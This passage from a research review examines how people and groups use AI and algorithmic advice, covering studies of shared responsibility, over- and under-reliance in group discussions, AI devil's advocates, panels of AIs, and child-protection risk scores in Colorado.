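People who had played alone were more likely to join a group after a bad result than after a good one, and the worse the result, the more likely they were to join. The second pattern was statistically significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.04) and in the pooled data (p = 0.01), but not in the smaller experiment (p = 0.17). About half of the participants (60 of 125 and 269 of 496) made the same choice in more than 90% of rounds, so their results hardly affected whether they joined a group.

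Bad results also made people leave groups, so part of the effect is a general tendency to try something different after a loss. That tendency doesn't explain why the size of the loss mattered only after rounds people had played alone.

Another possible explanation is that losing made people doubt their own judgment and hope that five votes would do better than one. The other four votes came from earlier players who had no extra information, but participants may have trusted them anyway. A stricter test would offer a partner who shares the decision without giving an opinion on it, because anyone who still chose the partner would have to want something other than accuracy.

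Sharing responsibility also seemed to change how people chose. In groups, they paid less attention to the lotteries' expected value, and to the regret they might feel, than when they played alone. El Zein and Bahrami suggest that they may have felt less responsible or made less effort. When people got a bad result playing alone, expected value guided their next choice less, but this didn't happen if they had been in a group's majority. Deciding with others may keep a bad outcome from affecting people's next choice, but it may also make them less careful before the outcome.

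El Zein later used brain recordings to study shared responsibility. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, people who shared responsibility showed less sign of intending an action before they learned the outcome. When a group decision turned out well, they also showed more activity in brain regions associated with social and reward processing. This fits the idea that people in groups feel less like the cause of what happens but still enjoy a success, though brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels.

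Participants in the gambling task voted without speaking to each other. A person who consults a colleague and then decides alone may share less responsibility than someone who votes. It's unclear how much responsibility an AI can take on. Maier and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leib and colleagues in which whether advice came from a human or an AI affected how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour, but not how much others would pay to punish it.

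### Being able to justify the decision

El Zein and Bahrami describe a doctor who keeps a record of her colleagues confirming a diagnosis. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, she is better protected against regret and a malpractice claim. They also mention the intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and who still cite the agreement among agencies as their best excuse.

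People can regret a decision that nobody else knows about, but they need to justify it only if someone might ask. The lottery players were anonymous and answered to no one, so they could not have joined groups to protect their reputations. To isolate the wish for a justification, a researcher could tell people that they will have to explain their decision, then let them choose between a recorded conversation and the same conversation unrecorded. Those who want protection from blame or liability should prefer the recorded one, while those who want facts should have no preference.

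A more accurate AI could weaken this motive for people who follow its advice, because "the system recommended it" becomes a better excuse, but it may strengthen the motive for people who overrule it. When the person in the example overrules the 95% accurate AI, they are wrong about eight times out of nine, so they would probably want a colleague's agreement on record.

### What discussion does for an organisation

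Organisations also hold discussions for purposes other than accuracy. These can matter even when everyone would have made the right decision alone.

People first have to agree on what the problem is. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty, which is a lack of information, from equivocality, which arises when people can interpret the same information in several ways. They argue that a major problem for managers is a lack of clarity, not a lack of data. For example, an AI might correctly predict that a company's sales in one region will fall by a fifth, but managers could still disagree about whether the product is failing, the price is too high or the company should leave the region.

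Daft and Weick argue that an organisation's interpretation of events is more than the interpretations of its individual members, because organisations preserve knowledge and habits while people come and go. A better prediction reduces uncertainty, but it does little to reduce equivocality, which is the presence of several conflicting interpretations of the same situation. A chatbot can suggest interpretations too, but managers still need to agree on one.

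Discussion also helps show that people made a decision properly. *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (Feldman and March, 1981) explains why organisations gather information and then ignore it. According to a summary on the blog Eight to Late (2012), the more information decision-makers collect, the more competent they appear. A committee meeting can have the same effect even if nobody changes their mind. People still need to appear competent when the AI is accurate, but consulting it could become a way to do so. A hospital might then find it harder to defend a decision made without the software than one made without a meeting.

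Another purpose is to hear from the people a decision affects, such as the family in a child protection case. People care whether a procedure is fair as well as whether they like the result. An accurate risk score doesn't meet this need, because it doesn't give the family a chance to speak. It could even lead officials to stop holding hearings, since they may see little point in them once what families say rarely changes the decision. Talking to a colleague doesn't serve this purpose unless the family takes part or the colleague speaks for them.

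People may also carry out a decision more willingly if they helped to make it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were far more willing to use a statistical model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, which suggests that even a little control makes a result easier to accept. Meetings may build less commitment among people who are outvoted. In the lottery experiments, people who had voted with the majority were more likely to play in a group again than people who had been outvoted. If staff come to expect the AI to be right, they may need less persuading, so accuracy could partly replace discussion as a way to gain their commitment. It would help less with staff who object to the goal of a decision rather than the prediction behind it.

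The most direct evidence that AI is changing how colleagues talk to each other concerns the training of newcomers. One senior engineer told Anthropic it was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, although the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the people Anthropic interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together. In 2026 Fortune reported that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to find work lonely because everyone was working with their own AI agents. The company introduced hackathons and lunches where employees program in pairs. Fung, an engineering head at the company, said, "Every time I watch someone work, I learn something myself as well."

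An AI can answer the questions newcomers think to ask, but watching a colleague also teaches them things they would not have known to ask about. Newcomers used to learn these things as a by-product of asking colleagues for help. If they stop asking colleagues, their employer has to arrange this kind of learning, as Anthropic did.

Chow and colleagues found that junior staff were less inclined than managers to consult a colleague after using AI, by about half a point on the five-point scale. They suggest that AI puts junior workers' relationships with colleagues at greater risk. But they estimated the difference only from scenarios in which people used AI, so managers may seek more feedback whether or not they use it. Only 21 of the participants were managers.

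### Is the wish to talk algorithm aversion under another name?

A person can give the AI's advice full weight, showing no algorithm aversion, and still want to discuss it with someone. For example, a radiologist may accept that the software has found a tumour but ask a colleague how urgent it is. Screening programmes were already discussing cases on which two human readers disagreed long before AI could read mammograms.

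A fair test would show everyone the same recommendation, tell half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a human specialist, and let them all ask for a discussion. If the people told it came from an AI asked more often, aversion to AI could explain only the difference. None of the studies described here made this comparison, but some of their results suggest that aversion is not the whole explanation.

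Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. These people still leaned towards consulting a colleague after using AI. Their average ratings were about 3.6 out of 5 even for searches, the task with the lowest ratings.

Park and colleagues also asked participants whether they would use the same AI advisers for new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf. The advisers were the same in both cases, so the increase reflects reluctance to hand over a decision rather than a lower opinion of the advice. Some people might be just as reluctant to let a human adviser act for them, but the experiment did not test this.

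Some people probably want to talk to others before acting on AI advice because they dislike taking advice from a machine. In the investment experiments, most people said they preferred a human adviser, even though AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did. People who dislike AI advice may say they want to talk to others to be careful, so asking them for their reasons won't settle how often dislike is the cause.

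Discussion can also reduce reliance on AI even when the person who sought the discussion isn't averse to AI. In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, with 428 people, those who saw a peer's judgment next to every AI recommendation followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. When the peers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12% and under-reliance rose by about 6%. If a hospital's doctors follow an AI less after they begin consulting each other, they might be responding to what their colleagues told them rather than becoming averse to the AI.

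### How much do people want a human view?

The most direct way to measure demand for human discussion would be to let people buy it alongside AI advice of varying accuracy. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The experiment in which Lu and colleagues let people request a peer's judgment comes closest to answering this question. Only 34% of people asked at least once when the peers usually agreed with the AI, and 39% when they usually disagreed. Overall, participants requested a peer's judgment on about 15% of reviews. Asking took only a click and a moment's reading, but the one-word verdict from a stranger offered only a check, and none of the other things people may want from a conversation. The AI's accuracy was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a better AI would have led to fewer requests. The people who asked had less education and less knowledge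 of programming on average than those who never did. They may have asked because they were less sure of themselves.

Existing methods could measure demand for a conversation with another person. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants say which way they are leaning on a task, then choose between discussing it with a chatbot and saving the conversation for their final task. The researchers carry out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gives everyone a reason to answer honestly. Replacing the chatbot with a colleague would show what people are willing to give up to talk to a person. Anthis and colleagues used bidding to measure how much people valued a drawing tool, and the same method could put a price on a human conversation.

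Having a choice may change what people get out of a conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports studies in which people chose between a human and an AI for emotional support. AI support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they had not. If the same is true of advice, experiments that assign people to a human or an AI adviser may misjudge the value of conversations people seek out themselves. People's wish for human discussion could also change as they get used to talking to chatbots.

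The earlier example suggests what an experiment that varies the AI's accuracy should find. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 and a conversation takes $5 worth of time. In the 38 cases where the person disagrees with the 80% accurate AI, always following the AI gives 24 right answers, while following the majority of the person, the AI and the colleague gives 26.6. The conversation is worth about $6.80 per disagreement, so a person who cares only about accuracy should have it. With the 95% accurate AI, the conversation is worth nothing to that person because the colleague's opinion should never change the decision.

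Someone who would pay $8 to share the responsibility should want the conversation in both cases. If demand for conversation disappeared as the AI approached perfect accuracy, people would mostly have wanted facts and checks. If demand levelled off above zero, the remainder would reflect a wish to share responsibility, justify the decision or understand the reasons. Aversion to AI could also explain it, unless people wanted the conversation just as much after advice from a human specialist.

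Existing evidence suggests that demand for human discussion would level off above zero, because people who trust AI still say they want a colleague's view and losses lead some people to decide in groups that know no more than they do. But the evidence gives little idea of how high that level would be, because the ratings come from imagined scenarios, the lottery players could join a group for free, and most people who could have had a second opinion with one click never asked for one.

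## Do groups use AI advice better than individuals?

Groups may use AI advice better or worse than individuals. Any member who spots a mistake in a recommendation can warn the others, but members can also talk each other into following a wrong recommendation, or each can assume that someone else has checked it. Talking to colleagues before acting on the advice may also reassure people or let them share the responsibility, even if the decision is no better.

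### Judging defendants alone and in groups

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of groups and individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, the workers saw eight facts, such as age, race and current charge, and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that many US states have used.

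Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups, 49 of three people and 43 of two. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned the outcome for each. COMPAS was right on five of the eight (62.5%), about as often as the average participant (63.1%). Participants then judged six more defendants without feedback, earning $0.40 for each correct prediction. The groups discussed each defendant by text chat until all members chose the same answer. The researchers drew the defendants from a pool of 30, and COMPAS was right on 17 of those (56.7%).

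| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first three differences, but it could explain the difference in correct decisions (p = 0.45). Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the algorithm was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The algorithm was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, so these two effects nearly cancelled out. Following the algorithm every time would have given about 57% correct decisions, almost the same as the groups achieved.

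Groups were more willing than individuals to follow the algorithm but no better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Individuals matched its prediction 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for groups.

These rates include coincidental matches, because participants did not record their own answers before seeing the algorithm's. In a pilot without the algorithm, people matched its predictions in 42.3% of cases and were right in 47.5%, so coincidence alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 73%. But no groups worked without the algorithm, so the experiment cannot show how often groups would have agreed with it anyway. Assignment was also not fully random, because 22 of the 93 individuals were supposed to join a group but could not find enough partners.

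Groups had some advantages. When they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were about 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while groups were about 2 points less accurate. Groups and individuals clearly differed on only this one of seven fairness measures, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Neither groups nor individuals understood much about which facts influenced the algorithm's predictions.

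### How groups used the algorithm in their discussions

The chat logs help explain why groups followed the algorithm more. Each chat opened with an automated message giving the algorithm's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members cited the prediction to support their own view, and some repeated it later so the others would not forget it. Some groups never mentioned it.

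Groups also used the prediction to break ties. When one group discussed a man charged with stealing a car, one member thought he might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The unsure member was happy to go along with the others.

A confident objection could lead a group to overrule the algorithm. In another group, one member thought the case could go either way and pointed out that the algorithm predicted reoffending. A second disagreed because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others accepted this argument. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the algorithm when members have weak, conflicting opinions and overrule it when someone has a strong one.

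A simple calculation shows how much tie-breaking could matter. Suppose that group members judged defendants as the individuals did, independently of one another, and that groups of three followed the majority while pairs adopted the algorithm's answer whenever they disagreed. Groups would then match the algorithm in 77% of the cases where it was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, compared with actual figures of 76% and 68%. If pairs instead settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the calculated figures would be 66% and 54%.

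Tie-breaking could therefore account for most of the extra reliance, even if nobody was persuaded that the algorithm was right. Persuasion could also explain these figures, as could anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. If tie-breaking is the main cause, the extra reliance should be concentrated in the pairs. Analysing pairs and groups of three separately could show whether it is.

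Using an AI to settle a disagreement is sensible if the AI is accurate. When group members disagree about a yes/no question and have equally good reasons, following an AI that is right 95% of the time will usually give them the right answer, while following one that is right 57% of the time is only slightly better than flipping a coin.

### Teams that first answered alone

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that teams were less easily misled than individuals. They gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them (68%). The chatbot's first nine answers were all correct, to build participants' trust before its first mistake.

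Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The 22 people working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and gave a final answer. The others worked face to face in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before discussing the puzzle, while others discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's.

| | Before the chatbot's advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
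| Teams that saw the advice first | 58% | 79% |
| Teams that talked first | 50% | 75% |
| Individuals | – | 69% |

The figures before the advice combine team members' private answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. The teams that talked first relied on the chatbot least, whether it was right or wrong.

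But six teams are far too few to establish any of this. The chatbot was wrong on only six puzzles, so the teams had at most 36 chances to repeat one of its errors. The 4-point gap between the two kinds of team is less than one puzzle out of 19. No kind of participant was significantly more accurate than the chatbot. Teams were about 8 points more accurate than individuals, but by a rough calculation even that gap could be due to chance (p of about 0.08). That calculation treats all of a team's answers as independent, which overstates the evidence for a difference.

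The paper reports six teams, but its statistical tests and the average number of women per team are consistent with seven.

In Natali and colleagues' data, the chatbot's advice removed more errors than discussion did, although they conclude that discussion with peers was the most powerful way to improve performance. The two effects can be measured separately only in the teams that talked before seeing the advice. Those teams made 38 errors in total when the researchers combined their private answers, 32 after discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's advice.

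### Leaving the checking to someone else

Two people who watch for an aid's mistakes independently should catch more of them than one person would. If each person alone catches 60% of the mistakes, both would miss the same mistake only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would catch 84%.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared how two-person crews and individuals monitored an automated system. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated aid had failed to flag, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems.

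The aid itself seems to cause some of these missed problems. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people handling the same events with and without an aid. The aid raised overall accuracy from 83.68% to 88.67%, but people with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to flag than people without it. A second person would be most useful for catching these problems, but adding one made no difference in the crew experiment.

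If a crew of two catches only 60% of errors, the same share as one person working alone, then either each member is independently catching about 37% or both are missing the same errors. The first possibility is an example of social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than they would alone. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) lists social loafing among the reasons groups can make poor decisions.

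People may loaf because a partner's check makes their own less valuable. In the earlier example, a check costs $5 and catches 60% of errors that would otherwise cost $100 each. Someone working alone saves an average of $9 by checking an AI that is right 85% of the time. If a partner is also checking, a second check saves only $3.60, less than it costs, because the partner has already caught 60% of the errors. It then makes sense for only one of them to check, but if each assumes the other is doing it, neither will.

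None of the comparisons described here measured how much effort each group member made. Researchers could test for loafing by comparing what each member looks at before the discussion with what people look at when they expect to decide alone. They could also tell some members that a colleague has already checked the recommendation, to see whether those members then make less effort.

### A second opinion without a discussion

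In the film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues, seeing a peer's judgment without discussing it reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

This happened because people treated a peer's disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When the peer agreed with the AI, people did not follow the AI any more than those who saw no second opinion.

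A peer's disagreement was a poor reason to doubt this AI, which was right about 75% of the time overall. When peers who usually agreed with the AI objected to its answer, it was still right about 57% of the time. When peers who usually disagreed with it objected, it was right about 74% of the time, so their objections were almost no evidence that it was wrong. People who rejected the AI's answer whenever a peer objected would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

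Lu and colleagues let people choose whether to ask for a second opinion, thinking this might help them do better. Under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not clearly fall across everyone who had this option, including the majority who never used it.

The results looked better for the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person who could not ask for one. The people who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. When peers usually disagreed with the AI, asking for their views led people to follow fewer of its wrong answers but also to reject more of its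 right ones.

The 31 people chose to ask for a second opinion, so they may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how carefully they read the reviews. A better test would randomly give a second opinion to only half of the people who request one.

### Arguing against the AI on purpose

If a group follows an AI too readily, someone could act as devil's advocate and argue against a proposal whether or not they think it is wrong. People often do this badly because they struggle to defend views they don't hold. Researchers have therefore given the role to language models, which can produce objections on demand.

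Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with groups making risk predictions. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers* (2026), the groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under the right conditions. Because the reported benefit depended on those conditions, it does not support adding a devil's advocate to every discussion.

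In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance among people working alone, whether the AI performed well or badly. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with peers' judgments.

If a devil's advocate objects to every AI recommendation, an objection alone doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. It can help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if its objections are more convincing when the recommendation is wrong, or if they lead people to notice something about the case. Otherwise it only makes people more reluctant to follow the AI.

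An AI devil's advocate can also make it easier for someone to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups in which some members had more power than others. One junior member felt less isolated because of the AI's objections, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the AI was not worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

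### Several AIs that agree

Someone without colleagues to ask can consult several AIs instead. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people each made 50 yes/no predictions about income, reoffending or whether two people on a speed date would want to meet again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants' first answers.

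Advice from three AIs helped more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. Final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and the typical score on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not detectably better than one on any task. If AIs with 70% accuracy made independent errors, the majority of three would be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But these AIs were small models trained on the same 500 cases for each task, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

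People's reliance on a panel of three depended heavily on whether it was unanimous. The table shows how often people switched to the panel's majority answer after first giving a different one.

| Task | Right answer, all three agree | Right answer, one dissents | Wrong answer, all three agree | Wrong answer, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
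| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When all three AIs agreed, people were much more likely to accept their answer, whether it was right or wrong. The agreement didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and in the reoffending and dating tasks they accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because each person saw few cases in which all three AIs were wrong and their own first answer was right.

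Following a unanimous panel of AIs can still be a good policy, because agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. Tsuchiya and Baba found that the AIs outperformed people when the AIs agreed with each other. But people may give agreement too much weight when the AIs share the same weaknesses. Someone could also exploit this tendency by running many copies of a system to create an artificial majority.

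Some participants said they changed their answer because a majority seemed more likely to be right, which is a reasonable use of the evidence. Others felt they had to go along with the panel. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or reliance. Human colleagues may exert stronger pressure, because people have to keep working with them.

With five AIs, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch their answers in the reoffending and dating tasks. A three-to-two split lowered people's confidence and did not improve their answers. Showing a minority view can therefore be useful, but a nearly even split gives people more to read without helping them decide.

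### Why the results differ

Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied on the advice more than individuals did, Natali and colleagues found that they relied on it less, and Skitka and colleagues found no difference in errors. The results probably differ partly because people saw the advice, formed their own opinions and talked in different orders. The groups judging defendants saw the algorithm's prediction before anyone had committed to an answer. In the puzzle teams, the four members first answered privately, so anyone who had solved a puzzle could argue for the solution when the chatbot was wrong.

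Answering privately first can't explain the whole difference between the teams and the individuals, because the individuals did it too. But it may matter more in a team. If each of the four members is right on half of the puzzles and their errors are independent, at least one has the right answer 94% of the time. The benefit depends on that person speaking up and convincing the others.

The teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's advice were also the most likely to reject that advice when it was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that discussion had entrenched these teams' opinions, but the teams also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two minutes to discuss it.

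Salimzadeh and Gadiraju found that pairs could still use AI advice well after committing to an answer. Their 256 participants worked in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes, first without advice and then again after seeing an AI's advice. Accuracy rose after the advice, especially when pairs had more factors to consider, and the researchers attribute this to pairs combining the advice with their own judgment. No participants worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether pairs used the advice better than individuals would have.

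How groups use AI advice also depends on the task. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right. Nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant will reoffend, so disagreements are harder to settle, and deferring to the algorithm is a convenient way to end them. But uncertainty doesn't always push groups towards the AI. In Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's study, pairs disagreed with it more when travel conditions were uncertain.

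Groups with more varied opinions may also rely less on an AI. Before the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how strongly each person associated race and the seriousness of the charge with reoffending. The 13 groups whose members differed most matched the algorithm in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were no more accurate. Group size may explain part of the result, because a group counted as diverse only if all its members differed from each other, which was more likely in groups of two than in groups of three.

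Variety helps more directly when members know different facts. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 teams a problem in which the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option, and teams could find the right one only by combining facts that individual members held. Teams often fail at this because they spend their time on what everyone already knows. Teams with a ChatGPT-based member that had all the facts chose more accurately than all-human teams. Teams whose AI had only some of the facts did not, and they mistrusted the AI and used its information less well.

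The same change in reliance can help or hurt depending on how accurate the AI is. Discussion made people follow the algorithm more in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, while second opinions made people follow the AI less in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The table applies these changes to AIs of different accuracy. For Lu and colleagues' experiment, it uses the second opinions from peers who usually agreed with the AI.

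| AI's accuracy | Change in accuracy from group discussion | Change in accuracy from second opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.4 points | +2.0 points |
| 75% | +6.0 points | −1.6 points |
| 95% | +11.6 points | −5.2 points |

These projections assume that people would follow each AI's right and wrong answers as often as they did in the original experiments. The AI's accuracy would probably change those habits somewhat, as the earlier experiments with feedback found. Still, the calculation shows why a single experiment cannot establish whether groups use AI advice better. With a 95% accurate algorithm, Chiang and colleagues' experiment might have shown a large benefit from discussion, even though the groups were no better at spotting its mistakes. Those groups would still have been right only about 74% of the time, far less often than the algorithm.

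## What happens when working teams discuss an algorithm's recommendation?

Most laboratory experiments study groups of strangers who discuss a few cases for a small payment. Working teams often have information about a case that the algorithm does not use, and their decisions affect real people. Most research on how such teams use an algorithm's output comes from child protection, where teams decide which reported families to investigate, and breast screening, where radiologists decide which women to recall.

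### A risk score for reported families

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers go through new reports each weekday morning. One member usually looks up records while another takes notes. Someone reads the allegation aloud, and the team talks until everyone agrees whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

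The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. It depends mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection services and does not factor in the new allegation. Teams therefore cannot decide from the score alone, because state law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. If the new allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, the family does not qualify for an investigation, however long its history.

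Over 17 months, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether the team could see each child's score, for 4,681 children who appeared on 2,832 reports. Children who were reported again kept the same assignment. Workers did not have to consult the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. Among the 3,431 children reported in the first year, those whose score was available to the team went on to average 0.15 hospital visits for injuries, compared with 0.21 for the others. That is 29% fewer visits, with a margin of error from about 6% to 51%. Teams investigated the same share of children in both groups and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score.

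The improvement seems to have come from investigating different children while keeping the total number of investigations the same. Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score and in about 11% when it had one. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later when the team had the score, though that difference was only borderline significant. Because assignment was random, both groups began with a similar mix of risks, so this difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe.

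Much of the evidence concerns a small number of children. About 1.6% of children without the score were among the 1% of all children with the most harm, compared with 0.5% of those with it, a difference of about 20 children. The overall result held when researchers counted only whether a child had made each kind of visit, so it does not depend on a few children who went to hospital many times. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which makes it less likely that families in one group avoided hospitals.

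Grimon and Mills also found that when teams did not see the algorithm's scores, Black children with below-median scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children. When teams saw the scores, the two groups were about equally likely to face one. The size of this change is very uncertain because the study included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

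### How the score changed the discussion

If teams did not act on high scores, they must have used the score in some other way. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams wrote during meetings. Two general methods of text analysis showed no pattern, so the researchers counted words in categories they expected the score to affect. With the score available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain timing words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039).

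Grimon and Mills argue that the score summarised the family's history, so teams could concentrate on what the new report added. Seeing a score for every child in the household may also have reminded teams to consider the siblings. Teams took about as long to reach a decision with the score as without it, so they apparently spent the time differently. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

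This evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries. The researchers chose the word categories after other methods had failed, and both changes are small. The trial also cannot show whether the number itself helped or whether looking up any score would have prompted teams to think harder about a family's history.

Grimon and Mills estimated that investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would not have reduced harm compared with letting teams consult the score and decide for themselves. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom it would have skipped came to no extra harm. Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth, with little benefit, because teams with the score were already picking out most of the high-scoring children in danger.

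Every team in the trial held a discussion, whether or not it had the score. The trial therefore shows that the score improved teams' decisions, but not that teams used it better than a single worker would have. Grimon and Mills suggest only that the need to reach a consensus may have played a part.

### Transcripts from Douglas County

Notes record little of what people say. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Teams in these meetings discussed 207 reports, for an average of 12 minutes each. The county had just introduced a similar 20-point score. Teams with access to it first reviewed the family's records and the new report and reached a provisional view. They then looked up the score and made a final decision.

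When the score matched their view, workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They gave little weight to mid-range scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another considered such scores useless because the team had to decide yes or no. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered care, which could have helped teams set a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

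When the score conflicted with their own judgment, workers usually explained it away. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events, exaggerated particular risk factors such as a parent's drinking, or left out context. One team decided not to investigate a child who scored 19 because the concerns "are from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. In another case, workers suspected the score reflected allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

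Some of these objections were sound, since the algorithm does ignore the new report. Others came from workers who mistakenly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this algorithm does not use criminal records. The workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. But if a score is unreliable because it leaves out the new report, it is just as unreliable when it matches the team's view. Workers who doubt only the scores that contradict them will become more confident when a score agrees with them and won't change their minds when it doesn't, so the scores can rarely correct them.

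The researchers found that a high score changed the decision on two reports. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said they were not comfortable leaving it there, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

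Across the transcribed reports, the score had no detectable relationship with the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). There were so few reports that the odds of an investigation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 times as high when the score is ten points higher. The meetings also took place soon after the county introduced the score, and the workers knew researchers were filming them.

The transcripts come from a larger trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, which gave randomly chosen teams in the county access to the score. Eiermann and colleagues describe the score's effects as modest. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to set aside low-risk ones. This may be because workers fear leaving a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

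### Do the findings from the two counties agree?

The Colorado trial found a large fall in injuries, while the Douglas County transcripts show that teams mostly set the score aside. Both can be true if a score can change what teams discuss without determining what they decide. Teams in neither county simply followed the score, and Eiermann and colleagues counted only decisions that teams reversed after looking at it. That count would not include a team that asked better questions because of the score and then reached a better decision.

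The results from the Colorado trial and Douglas County are also closer than they look. In the Colorado trial, the score led investigators to find injuries in about 5 more of every 100 children they visited. Teams investigated about 30% of reports, so that is roughly 1.5 more cases per 100 reports, or about three in 207. Teams in Douglas County changed two decisions across 207 reports, and they had the score for only some of those reports. The score probably changed more decisions in the Colorado trial than the number of extra injuries found, but the comparison shows that a few better choices can matter a lot when serious harm is rare.

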